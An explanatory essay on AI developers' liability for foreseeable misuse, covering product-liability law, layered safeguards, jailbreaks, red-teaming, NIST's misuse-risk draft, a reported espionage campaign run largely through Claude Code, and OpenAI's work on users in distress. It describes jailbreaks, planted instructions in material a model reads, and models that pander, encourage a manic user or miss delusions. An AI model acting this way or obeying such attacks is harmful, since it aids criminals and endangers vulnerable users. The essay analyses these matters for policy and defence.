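# Foreseeable misuse of AI products and the responsibility of developers whose safeguards can be bypassed

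## What foreseeable misuse means and what safeguards can do

Foreseeable misuse is the use of a product for something other than its intended purpose, in a way that a careful maker would expect from ordinary knowledge of human behaviour. The concept comes from product safety and from product liability law, which determines when a maker must pay for harm its product causes. Lawmakers, regulators and courts now apply it to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into many products. The developer of a model that can draft a tenant's letter to a landlord knows before release that swindlers could also use it to write to pensioners.

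Developers respond with safeguards, meaning any measures that make misuse harder, rarer or easier to detect. No safeguard yet built stops every attempt, so regulators and courts have to decide which misuses a developer should have expected and how much credit to give it for an imperfect safeguard.

### Intended use and misuse

Kitchen chairs are made for sitting, but chair makers know that people also stand on them to change light bulbs. A chair that collapses under a standing adult therefore has a safety problem, even though it wasn't sold as a ladder. If someone ties four chairs together as a raft and drowns, the maker had no reason to expect that use.

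If a company supplies a chatbot as a writing assistant, drafting a business email is its intended purpose. Drafting a phishing email, which tricks the reader into handing over money or passwords, is a misuse the company should expect. The legal scholar Krook (2026) recounts in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that when researchers asked Grok for a phishing email, it produced one aimed at elderly people. Unforeseeable misuse is harder to illustrate, because people can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything. One example might be a gang that asks the chatbot to name a random day of the week and burgles a warehouse on that day. The chatbot would have played a part in the crime, but even a careful developer would not have planned for it.

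The usual definition of foreseeable misuse comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, a manual from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for committees that draft safety standards. It defines intended use as use that follows the information supplied with the product or, where there is none, "generally understood patterns of usage". Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A note adds that this covers the behaviour of all types of users, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999) has almost the same wording. KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a note from a German workplace-safety body, explains that European machinery law also requires manufacturers to consider more than the intended use. The European Union's AI Act has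 its own version of the definition.

American courts arrived at a similar rule through case law. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, from In Compliance Magazine, traces the history. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, the California case that founded modern product liability, the court referred only to a product "unsafe for its intended use". Later decisions widened the test to include uses the maker should have foreseen. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practitioners, summarized the case law in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under section 2(b), which NYU Law (2014) reproduces in a course outline, a product is defective in design when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks of harm. The official comments extend this to foreseeable misuse, alteration and modification. A Restatement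 has no binding force until a court adopts it. New Jersey Courts quote the rule in their material on design defects, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt it, in an opinion that the Pennsylvania Courts publish.

The test was widened from intended use to reasonably foreseeable use because a maker could shrink its liability under the older test by describing the intended use narrowly. Popper and Adler, in *The Misuse of Product Misuse*, argue that when a use is reasonably foreseeable, the maker's contrary intention should not be a ground for denying liability.

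But almost any misuse can look foreseeable in hindsight. One court held that reasonable foresight does not extend to "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination", but that phrase gives little guidance. In Compliance Magazine gives examples of court decisions from David Owen's treatise on product liability. Courts found it foreseeable that teenagers would pour cologne on a candle to scent it, but not that someone would hurl a beer bottle at a utility pole. They disagreed on whether it was foreseeable that young people would rock a vending machine until it fell on them.

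That list also includes disabling a machine's safety devices as foreseeable behaviour, the closest parallel in the older law to defeating an AI model's safeguards. Standards for medical devices are less clear. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, an entry in the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute (ISS), notes that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. But the Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, gives a hospital technician switching off a respirator's alarms as an example of "abnormal use", a separate category that also includes sabotage. Both sides in a lawsuit would therefore have some support, the developer for calling deliberate circumvention abnormal and the claimant for calling it predictable.

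The law usually requires the kind of harm to have been foreseeable, but not its exact course. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Foreseeable risk of injury; misuse* (2025), a jury instruction with a commentary for judges, states that if the use and the risk it creates are foreseeable, the injured person need not prove that anyone foresaw the particular harm. Crashing is not an intended use of a car, but it is foreseeable, so manufacturers must design cars with crashes in mind. The commentary also cites a case in which a driver had used a tyre strap to tie luggage to a roof rack, which the court thought so unforeseeable that no jury should hear the claim.

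Whether a misuse of an AI product counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. A user's attempt to get help with fraud is foreseeable under any approach, but the particular user and sequence of messages that succeed almost never are. The New Mexico approach favours the broader description, so under it a developer gains little by showing that the user's method was new.

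### Reasonable care as a balance

Foresight alone does not make a developer negligent. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person in the same position would take, and the best-known statement of how to weigh them concerns a barge. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to divide the losses from the sinking of the *Anna C*, which broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. The barge struck a tanker's propeller and went down with a cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left the day before, and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand held that the owner should have had someone there during working hours. The owner's duty, in Hand's account, depended on the probability of an accident (P), the loss if it happened (L)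 and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A precaution is due when

B < P × L

Suppose, using invented figures, that a misuse has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a safeguard that costs $50,000 and prevents the misuse entirely is required. If it prevents the loss only nine times in ten, it still removes $90,000 of expected loss and is still required. A second $50,000 safeguard that halves the remaining $10,000 would save only $5,000, so the developer may leave it out. For an imperfect safeguard, the developer therefore compares its cost (B) with the amount by which it reduces the expected loss (P × L).

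The burden, B, includes over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests, as well as financial cost. A safeguard that blocks fraud will also block some novelists and fraud investigators. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in June 2026 that many users had complained that the safeguards on its Fable model were too broad.

Hand's formula is less exact than it looks. For a rare catastrophe, nobody has a good estimate of P, and L may be so large that almost any precaution seems due. Krook expects developers to answer that the benefits of AI outweigh even large risks, and objects that companies which predict the benefits so confidently are badly placed to call the harms unpredictable. Hand thought no general rule could settle when an attendant must be aboard, since the danger rises in a storm or a crowded harbour and "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He also reasoned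 that, in the rush of a wartime harbour, the owner should have expected that other people might handle the moorings carelessly. A person can therefore be at fault for failing to guard against somebody else's fault. This reasoning carries over well to AI misuse, except that the other person often acts on purpose, and courts are slower to hold one party responsible for another's deliberate wrong.

What other firms do also matters. Krook explains that under the English *Bolam* rule, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts, provided the practice survives logical scrutiny. Under that condition, a careless practice is not excused merely by being common across the industry. Krook sees a baseline forming around outside audits, risk analysis and red-teaming, in which people or programs try to misuse a system to find its weaknesses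 before others exploit them.

### Layers of safeguards

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) survey the available measures in the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts helped to prepare the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Developers "still cannot fully prevent" general-purpose systems from doing even well-known and plainly harmful things, such as giving instructions for crimes, but they can make such misuse much harder.

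Safeguards start in training, where developers can remove dangerous material from the data so that the model never learns it. They then train the model on human ratings to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. But filters for training data make mistakes, especially across many languages, and whether a virology paper is harmful depends on who reads it. Human approval is also an imperfect sign of good behaviour, and a model that learns to please its raters may pander to its users.

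Developers place classifiers around the trained model. These are separate models or components that screen inputs and outputs and block what they classify as harmful. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Access checks restrict riskier capabilities to authorised users. Developers can also monitor a user's interactions for signs of malicious use and end the service for that user. Some misuse looks too much like ordinary use to detect, and developers can mistakenly take action against safety researchers. A banned user may also open another account.

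Every safeguard misses some harmful requests, so developers layer several, which engineers call defence-in-depth. If three safeguards each miss one harmful request in ten, and they fail independently, only one in 1,000 gets through. Their independence is doubtful, because an attacker can look for an input that defeats all three.

In 1999, ISO/IEC ranked safety measures for ordinary products, putting safe design first, protective devices second and information for users third. It warned against using the later measures as substitutes for better design. By that ranking, keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model takes priority over adding a classifier, which takes priority over adding a line to the terms of use.

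### Jailbreaks and the limits of testing

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to provide help its safeguards were meant to block. Some jailbreaks produce one mildly objectionable answer, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, so an attacker needs to find it only once.

Developers defend against jailbreaks partly by adversarial training, in which they collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them. Because this training depends on specific examples of failure, defences tend to lag behind new attacks. Bengio and colleagues call the result a "cat and mouse" game. In one project they describe, members of the public contributed over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They also present developer-reported success rates for a related type of attack, in which someone plants hidden instructions in material the model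 reads. Between May 2024 and August 2025, the reported rates were lower for newer models but still relatively high.

Testing can find jailbreaks but cannot prove that none exist, because there are far more possible inputs than anyone could try. If 3,000 independent random attempts all fail, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about one in 1,000. A service that receives a million such attempts a day could still let through up to about 1,000 of them. Attackers can exceed even this rate, because they study what almost worked and try again rather than sampling at random.

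Anthropic reported that its own staff, government bodies and outside firms had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. It added that probably no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance, and that narrower jailbreaks exist for every safeguard the industry uses. A company has an interest in saying so, but the independent evidence supports the same conclusion. Product-safety standards have never required perfection either. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and call the risk that remains after protective measures "residual risk". The level of risk society will tolerate changes as better protection becomes affordable.

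Models with open weights are harder to safeguard. The weights are the numbers that make a model work, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model privately and retrain it to drop its refusals. According to Bengio and colleagues, the developer cannot recall the copies or make users install a fix. Filtering the training data helps more here, because a model is harder to misuse for something it never learned, but it too can remove useful abilities.

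### Duties, liability and blame

People who call a developer "responsible" for misuse may mean different things. They may mean that it had duties before release, which a regulator can enforce whether or not anybody suffers harm. Bengio and colleagues give the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 as examples. The European act's code of practice covers risk assessment and mitigation for the most advanced models, while the Californian statute requires companies to be open about their safety frameworks and to report incidents. Most other risk management was still voluntary when they wrote. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

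A person who sues a developer for negligence must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. Krook proposes strict liability, under which reasonable care is no defence, for AI that causes harm on the scale of a whole society. If a user jailbroke the model, the developer can argue that the user broke the chain of causation, a defence called *novus actus interveniens* (a new intervening act). Krook would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks of a model with sufficient safeguards, because otherwise a developer could build weak safeguards and escape liability whenever someone bypassed them.

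Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. A developer may satisfy every statute and still have acted badly, or pay under strict liability without having done anything wrong. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" where a learning machine acts in ways its maker could not predict, so that nobody seems to be to blame. In deliberate misuse the user is guilty, but that does not clear the developer, just as a burglar's guilt does not clear a locksmith who knowingly fitted a faulty lock.

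### A safeguard as evidence

In a dispute over foreseeable misuse, a safeguard is evidence both that the developer took care and that it foresaw the misuse. Developers build filters against requests they anticipate.

Makers of ordinary goods have long had this trouble with warning labels, which a claimant can present as an admission that the maker foresaw the conduct they warn against. A claimant can use an entry in a risk assessment the same way. In Compliance Magazine advises manufacturers to screen out some far-fetched hazards before the assessment begins, but to do so carefully, because a claimant may accuse them of ignoring remote but possible misuses.

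If the admission were decisive, developers would have an incentive not to look for risks. The law weakens that incentive by judging suppliers on what they should have anticipated, so a company that never tested its model cannot plead ignorance of what a competent test would have found. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis of fault in AI systems, compares a developer who ignores risk signals in a system's own logs with the tugboat operator in an older case, who had failed to acquire the means of knowing about a danger. The developer's position is arguably weaker than the operator's, since the developer already has the information. The analysis also treats the difference between brittle and robust safeguards as concrete evidence of whether the developer met its duty of care.

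A developer therefore loses little by admitting that it foresaw the common misuses of a general-purpose model, because everyone knows about them. The quality of the safeguard matters more, and so does what the developer learned after release. In Compliance Magazine points out that a first incident may not make a misuse foreseeable, but each further incident strengthens the argument that it is. Monitoring speeds this up, because an AI developer can watch attempts at misuse as they happen, whereas a chair maker may hear of an accident only when someone files a claim. A developer that has blocked 10,000 attempts at one kind of fraud has good evidence of care, but it will struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen the next one.

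## The NIST guidelines for anticipating misuse

If courts and regulators judge developers on the misuse they should have anticipated, developers need a way to anticipate it. The fullest official method is in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. The document, usually called AI 800-1, is the second public draft. The US AI Safety Institute, an office within NIST, issued the first in July 2024.

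Dual-use foundation models are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against those tasks. The guidelines cover deliberate misuse, not accidents. Conrad Stosz, the institute's director of policy, said in 2024 that this includes both speculative dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and current harms, such as fake intimate images of real people, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

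NIST sets seven objectives: identify potential misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor what happens afterwards, and disclose how this was done. Jailbreaking falls under measuring, reducing and monitoring risk. The theft objective doesn't cover it, because a person who jailbreaks a model is usually misusing a legitimate account.

### A draft that NIST never finished

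In early December 2026, NIST still listed the second draft among its updates, with no final version. Five days after the draft came out, President Trump had revoked the executive order on which it was partly based. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The agency has since worked on narrower documents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026, covers tests in which a program gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft from November 2026, covers measuring how much a model improves what a person can do. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST now uses in its titles.) Both concern measurement, which is only one of the seven objectives in AI 800-1.

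The NIST draft is voluntary and creates no legal duty, but a claimant could still cite it as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, since a federal agency wrote it and revised it after public comment. The developer could fairly reply that NIST describes its practices as examples and accepts that other practices may serve as well. NIST asks only that a developer who departs from its examples keep similar records and explain why the alternative is at least as good.

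### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

The method starts before training, when a developer can still change what goes into the model. Under Practice 1.1, the developer forecasts the new model's capabilities from "proxy models", models already in use that are likely to resemble it. NIST recommends starting with widely used and studied ones. The developer finds out how often people misused them, how useful they proved for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards worked. Less similar models can help too. If a weaker model already presents a risk, the developer should prioritize testing the stronger one for it.

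The developer then records how it expects the new model to differ from the proxy and how uncertain the forecast is. If the forecast does not rule out a dangerous capability, NIST suggests measuring the model's capabilities more often during training and planning for more safeguards. It also suggests giving outside experts access to partly trained versions. For a chatbot that people will consult in distress, those experts would include clinicians.

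A developer that uses proxy models to follow Practice 1.1 ought to know about misuse of competitors' similar products as well as complaints about its own, because both are evidence of how its product could be misused. This method is weakest for the most capable model on the market, because its developer has no comparable model to study. NIST concedes that adding data, computing power or parameters often improves performance, but that developers can't precisely predict which capabilities will appear as a result.

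### Writing a threat profile

Under Practice 1.2, developers turn the forecast into a list of threat profiles. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how much the model helps with each task, and the harm itself. One capability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a foreign government would make different uses of a model that finds software flaws. NIST wants developers to draw on real data, case studies or expert opinion, to explain why they think the list covers enough, and to plan for additions.

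Invoice fraud is a simple example. The actor is a group of five people with ordinary computer skills and a chatbot subscription. They impersonate a company's supplier and ask an accounts clerk to send the next payment to a new bank account. The harm is the lost money and the resulting trouble for the real supplier. The figure of six accounts in the table and all the numbers in the later calculation are invented.

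| Task | Without the model | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Find companies and their suppliers | Possible but slow | Faster searching and sorting |
| Write in the supplier's name | Possible, often with language errors | Fluent messages in many languages |
| Answer the clerk's questions | A few conversations at a time | Many conversations at once |
| Obtain bank accounts to receive payments | About six a month | Nothing |
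| Move the money before the bank reverses the payment | Possible | Nothing |

The guidelines deal mainly with threats to public safety that are much larger than a fraud of this size, although NIST lists AI-enabled fraud among the problems that developers should work on with others. For chemical and biological weapons, an appendix suggests three kinds of non-state actor: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual scientist with advanced training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The developer assesses each actor's knowledge, time, materials and ability to get around safeguards. Government agencies may have to supply part of this profile, since they hold information about such people that companies can't see.

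According to the appendix, detailed profiles are mainly needed when a model may extend what malicious actors can already do with chemical or biological agents. In other cases, a comparison with proxy models is usually enough.

### Estimating marginal risk

Practice 1.3 asks the developer to estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. NIST defines risk as a combination of the two, so the estimate has the same ingredients as the P × L in Judge Hand's formula. But the guidelines apply only to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools:

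marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

Suppose the fraudsters could send 200 messages a month without the model, and 1% of them led to a payment of $20,000. They would collect two payments, or $40,000. With the model, they send 1,000 messages, and 1.5% of them succeed. That would bring in 15 payments, but the group can get only six bank accounts a month and can use each one only once. It collects six payments, or $120,000, so the model's marginal risk is $80,000 a month. If 50 such groups exist, the total is $4 million a month.

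An estimate based only on the model's writing ability, ignoring the rest of the chain of tasks, would have put the group's takings at $300,000. The chain also affects how much a safeguard helps. A filter that blocked half of the group's messages would leave 500, enough for seven or eight successful deceptions, so the group could still fill all six accounts without reducing its takings. A filter that blocked four-fifths would cut the takings to $60,000, provided that the group didn't make up the difference by other means. Banks could achieve the same result by halving the number of accounts the group can open. NIST says more generally that controls outside the model, such as restrictions on dangerous materials, may matter more to the real risk than the model does.

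The baseline is the most contestable part of the method. NIST tells developers to include in it the tools that malicious actors already have, including existing AI models. This is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally useful one is freely available, but it can hide a large change over many releases. If each of ten successive models raises fraudsters' takings by 10% over the one before, no developer has added much, yet takings have grown to about 2.6 times the original level. A developer could also point to a rival's weak safeguards as a reason for not improving its own. NIST asks developers to update their estimates as conditions change and to compare past predictions with what happened, but it doesn't set a fixed date or set of tools against which everyone must measure.

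Measuring the difference is also hard. The most direct approach is an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well two groups of people do a task, one with an AI system and one without. For invoice fraud, volunteers could write supplier emails with and without the model, and experienced clerks could say which ones they would have believed. NIST regards tests of people and AI working together as the only directly meaningful measure when nobody can separate the human's share of the task from the model's. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners who work on such studies and identifies methodological problems at every stage. The reported solutions include standard libraries of tasks.

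Because these studies are expensive, NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests. A model that fails an easy version of a task probably can't do the hard one, so the developer can often skip the laboratory trial. If the model passes, the developer still needs to look more closely, because alarming results on simple tests may not hold up under realistic conditions.

### Red-teaming the safeguards

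Practice 4.2 addresses whether someone could bypass a model's safeguards and use the capabilities that testing has revealed. NIST recommends giving a red team a definite goal, a measure of success and a reason to try hard. It also recommends a setting similar to the one in which the public will use the model.

The team often can't pursue the real goal because doing so would be dangerous or hurt people. It then needs a substitute that is at least as easy to achieve. A team testing for fraud, for example, might try to get the model to produce one convincing opening message, though a real fraud would need a whole correspondence. If the team can't manage even that, the developer has some reassurance that the full fraud would fail too. The developer would learn very little from a failure if the substitute were harder than the real goal.

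The testing team should have relevant expertise and varied perspectives, and it should be independent of the developer, with no incentive to report good news. It should also know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. An attacker's resources are harder to match, because fraudsters may work at a problem for a year, while testers have perhaps two weeks. NIST suggests compensating by giving the testers deeper access to the model or by splitting a complex task into pieces. The developer can also test the model with and without its safeguards to see how much protection they provide, and can vary the team's access, from an ordinary account up to the model's weights, to find the lowest level at which the team succeeds.

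Testers need legal protection because their work usually breaks the terms of service. NIST recommends waiving those terms and the testers' liability. But a company can waive only its own rights, and criminal law still restricts any test that might produce images of child abuse.

After a red-team exercise, the developer records the risk it tested for, the goal, the team's composition and expertise, the time, resources and access the team had, how far it succeeded, and how the testers interpreted the result. A report that "red-teamers found no serious problems" means very little without those details, since it could describe three generalists working for an afternoon.

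In September 2023, OpenAI invited applications to a standing network of paid outside red-teamers, whom it would choose for their expertise and range of backgrounds. Its system card for GPT-4o, released in 2024, describes more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages. They tested successive versions of the model at different stages of training and safety work.

The range of testers and their access to unfinished versions fit NIST's advice well. Their independence is less certain, because OpenAI selects them, pays them and often requires them to sign confidentiality agreements. The work was also broader than the exercise in Practice 4.2, because OpenAI asked the testers to explore what the model could do and look for new risks as well as stress-test its safeguards. Exploration can reveal a misuse that nobody has written a profile for, but it doesn't produce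 a success rate to compare with the next version's, so a developer would do well to combine it with the Practice 4.2 exercise.

If the remaining risk is too high, NIST advises the developer to add safeguards, restrict the release or delay it. It also suggests leaving a "margin of safety", because it assumes attackers will learn more after release than the red team did before it. The margin should be wider where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

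### Learning from observed misuse

Threat profiles go out of date, so in Objective 6 NIST recommends that developers monitor how people use the model and correct the profiles. Automated checks come first, and human reviewers examine the cases those checks flag. Developers should also plan in advance how to respond to incidents and how each one will affect later decisions about development and release. NIST also recommends channels for reporting misuse, payments to people who find flaws, and a promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test the model in good faith.

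*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, gives an example of this process. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic staff noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, a tool that lets the Claude model write and run software for a user. They concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using it to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attempts succeeded.

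The operators had deceived the model about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign, with people intervening at a few decision points. The model made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work. Over the next ten days, the company investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then expanded its detection systems and developed better classifiers for malicious activity.

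The use of Claude Code for break-ins was foreseeable before this campaign came to light. In August 2025 Anthropic had reported that a criminal used the tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The November report added that a state-backed group could hand over most of an operation to the model. In a threat profile for hacking, the supply of skilled people had been a bottleneck, like the bank accounts in the fraud example, but the campaign suggested that it was becoming less of a constraint. Any company with a similar coding tool now had a proxy model to learn from, and would find it hard to argue later that it couldn't have expected such an attack.

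Some security researchers criticised the report because it lacked the technical details they needed to check its claims or look for the same intruders in their own networks, which makes it weaker as shared evidence. NIST recommends that developers define which misuse events they will report, put verified reports into a standard format and, after weighing the risks of disclosure, share them with incident databases and other developers. If a company chooses which cases to publish and in how much detail, its competitors get only a partial picture of misuse.

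Nobody has yet settled who should do what after an incident. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on incident management in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work, along with possible new resources to help model developers prepare.

### What NIST concedes

NIST states that its recommended practices "cannot guarantee that actors will not misuse a foundation model". It calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle", and notes that models trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply if someone rephrases them. Few techniques exist for judging whether a safeguard is adequate under real conditions. Some of the objectives may not be achievable with current science, in which case the practices can only bring a developer closer to them.

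Bethany Abbate and Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, called the initial draft an important first step and praised its clarity about the difficulties, including the immature methods for evaluating safeguards.

In a dispute over a jailbreak, a developer can cite the concessions to show that even the government's experts knew of no complete defence, and a claimant can cite them to show that since January 2025 at the latest, every developer has had official notice that training a model to refuse is unreliable on its own. The claimant's argument seems stronger where a company relied on a single safeguard, because NIST lists several others, including releasing a model in stages. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of current practice from August 2026, covers most of the same measures.

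### Objections to the drafts

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Some questioned its scope. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) urged NIST to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. It also recommended that the guidelines cover networks of AI agents, through which one misuse can spread, and include a way to report incidents.

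The second draft only partly meets these requests. It includes a practice on reporting incidents, but its objectives don't treat networks of agents separately. It acknowledges that general-purpose models are hard to assess because people can use them in settings the developer never considered, but it doesn't sort threat profiles by how predictable they are. That distinction would have been useful because a developer can study in advance whether a model helps with a known laboratory procedure, while whether a chatbot's answer does harm may depend on who is asking and why.

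The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) responded to the first draft by recommending that NIST arrange the objectives by stage of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. NIST kept its seven objectives but included a diagram that places them around the life cycle. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the greater detail on timing.

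Following the guidelines still takes considerable work. The second draft contains 20 practices and suggests 36 kinds of record, from lists of threat profiles to the terms of a bounty programme. A large company can assign staff to this, but a small laboratory or university group may struggle. NIST says that developers should apply the practices in proportion to the risk and that implementation may vary with their size and resources. The emphasis on marginal risk also reduces the work, since a model that adds little to what is already available needs less scrutiny.

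Developers who publish their models' weights can't monitor copies that run on other people's computers. NIST revised the guidelines to make them more useful and proportionate for open models, and the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, reported that the agency had adopted many of its recommendations. The second draft suggests, for example, that a developer might offer a model through its own servers and study the effects before releasing the weights. It also suggests working with the platforms that host open models to deal with versions that people have altered for misuse.

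NIST responded to concerns about its emphasis on the initial developer by adding guidance for others in the supply chain, including cloud companies, app makers, app stores and outside auditors. The guidance still concentrates on the initial developer, which controls the model's first release and knows the most about how it works. That is reasonable, but the developer often sees only part of a misuse. For example, the invoice fraudsters might reach the model through another company's email app. The developer would then see the text, the app maker would see the customer's account, and the bank would see the payment. NIST encourages such companies to share information, but doesn't say which of them should be responsible for a fraud that any of them could have stopped.

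## How OpenAI consulted clinicians about users in distress

In 2025 OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians about ChatGPT users in mental distress and published some of the results. This is practitioner consultation, which means asking people who work with a harm how it comes about and what a good response looks like. Developers can use it to learn about predictable behaviour that NIST's threat profiles don't help much with, because those profiles begin with someone who wants to do harm. A suicidal person who talks to a chatbot late into the night isn't attacking anybody and may not be breaking any rule.

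### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, the month the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company over his death. It admitted that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later it might give an answer its training should have prevented.

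This can happen without a jailbreak attempt. Longer conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened, because each reply is another chance for an unsafe one. If each reply had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe (an invented figure), a user who received 500 replies would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one unsafe reply.

OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies they should have blocked. The company had concentrated on acute self-harm, so ChatGPT could miss other kinds of crisis. OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as playful and encourage it. In another post that month, OpenAI said that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

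*OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025), a sceptical article in Psychiatric Times, overstated OpenAI's August admission in its headline. OpenAI had said that its safeguards could fail, not that the failures had made people ill. That admission is still enough for a dispute about foresight, because after August 2025 OpenAI could hardly argue that it had not expected a long conversation to weaken its safeguards.

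OpenAI soon announced its first measures in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published in early September. The company said it would add parental controls and route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

### What the clinicians did

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had supported the work by October, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They belonged to a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. Each did at least one of four things: write ideal replies to prompts about mental health, analyse the model's replies, rate how safe they were, or give general advice. The figure of 170 therefore doesn't show how many clinicians rated replies.

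OpenAI organised the work around guides it calls taxonomies, which describe the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies to them. The guide on emotional reliance, for example, separates ordinary friendly use from an exclusive attachment to the model that damages a person's relationships, obligations or well-being. OpenAI mapped the types of harm before asking outside experts to review its definitions, so the clinicians mostly commented on the company's own list.

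One reply that OpenAI published shows why it needed help from clinicians. A frightened user says that aircraft are following them and stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, says plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, offers a few exercises to calm the panic, and suggests a professional, a friend or a crisis line. It has to take the person seriously without agreeing with the belief, which a filter that can only block or allow a message can't do.

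The company then used the guides to train the model further and to score its replies before and after release. It released the updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the standard tests for future models. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), other language models grade these tests, so the clinicians' judgement affects most of the scores only indirectly, through the written criteria those models apply.

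### How many people, and how much better

OpenAI estimated the share of weekly users who showed each kind of sign and measured the new model in several ways. The head counts in this table are based on the figure of 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave earlier that month.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
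| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Approximate number of people | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Replies that clinicians reviewed | 677 | 630 | 507 |
| Fall in undesired replies, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated score, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated score, October version of GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

The tests in the last two rows each used more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The psychosis and suicide tests covered a broader range of mental-health and self-harm conversations than the head counts do.

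Even a tiny percentage of users can be a large number of people. But the three groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly. Rare events are also hard to count because false alarms can inflate the total. For example, if 1,500 of every million users show signs of suicidal planning, a detector might correctly find 1,350 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, it adds about 1,000 false alarms, bringing the total to about 2,350.

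The automated score of 91% comes from conversations that OpenAI selected because they were likely to produce bad replies, so it doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. It also covers everything in the guide, not just referrals to crisis lines and other help. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* apparently misread the score, subtracting it from 100 to report that ChatGPT fails to direct people to such help 9% of the time.

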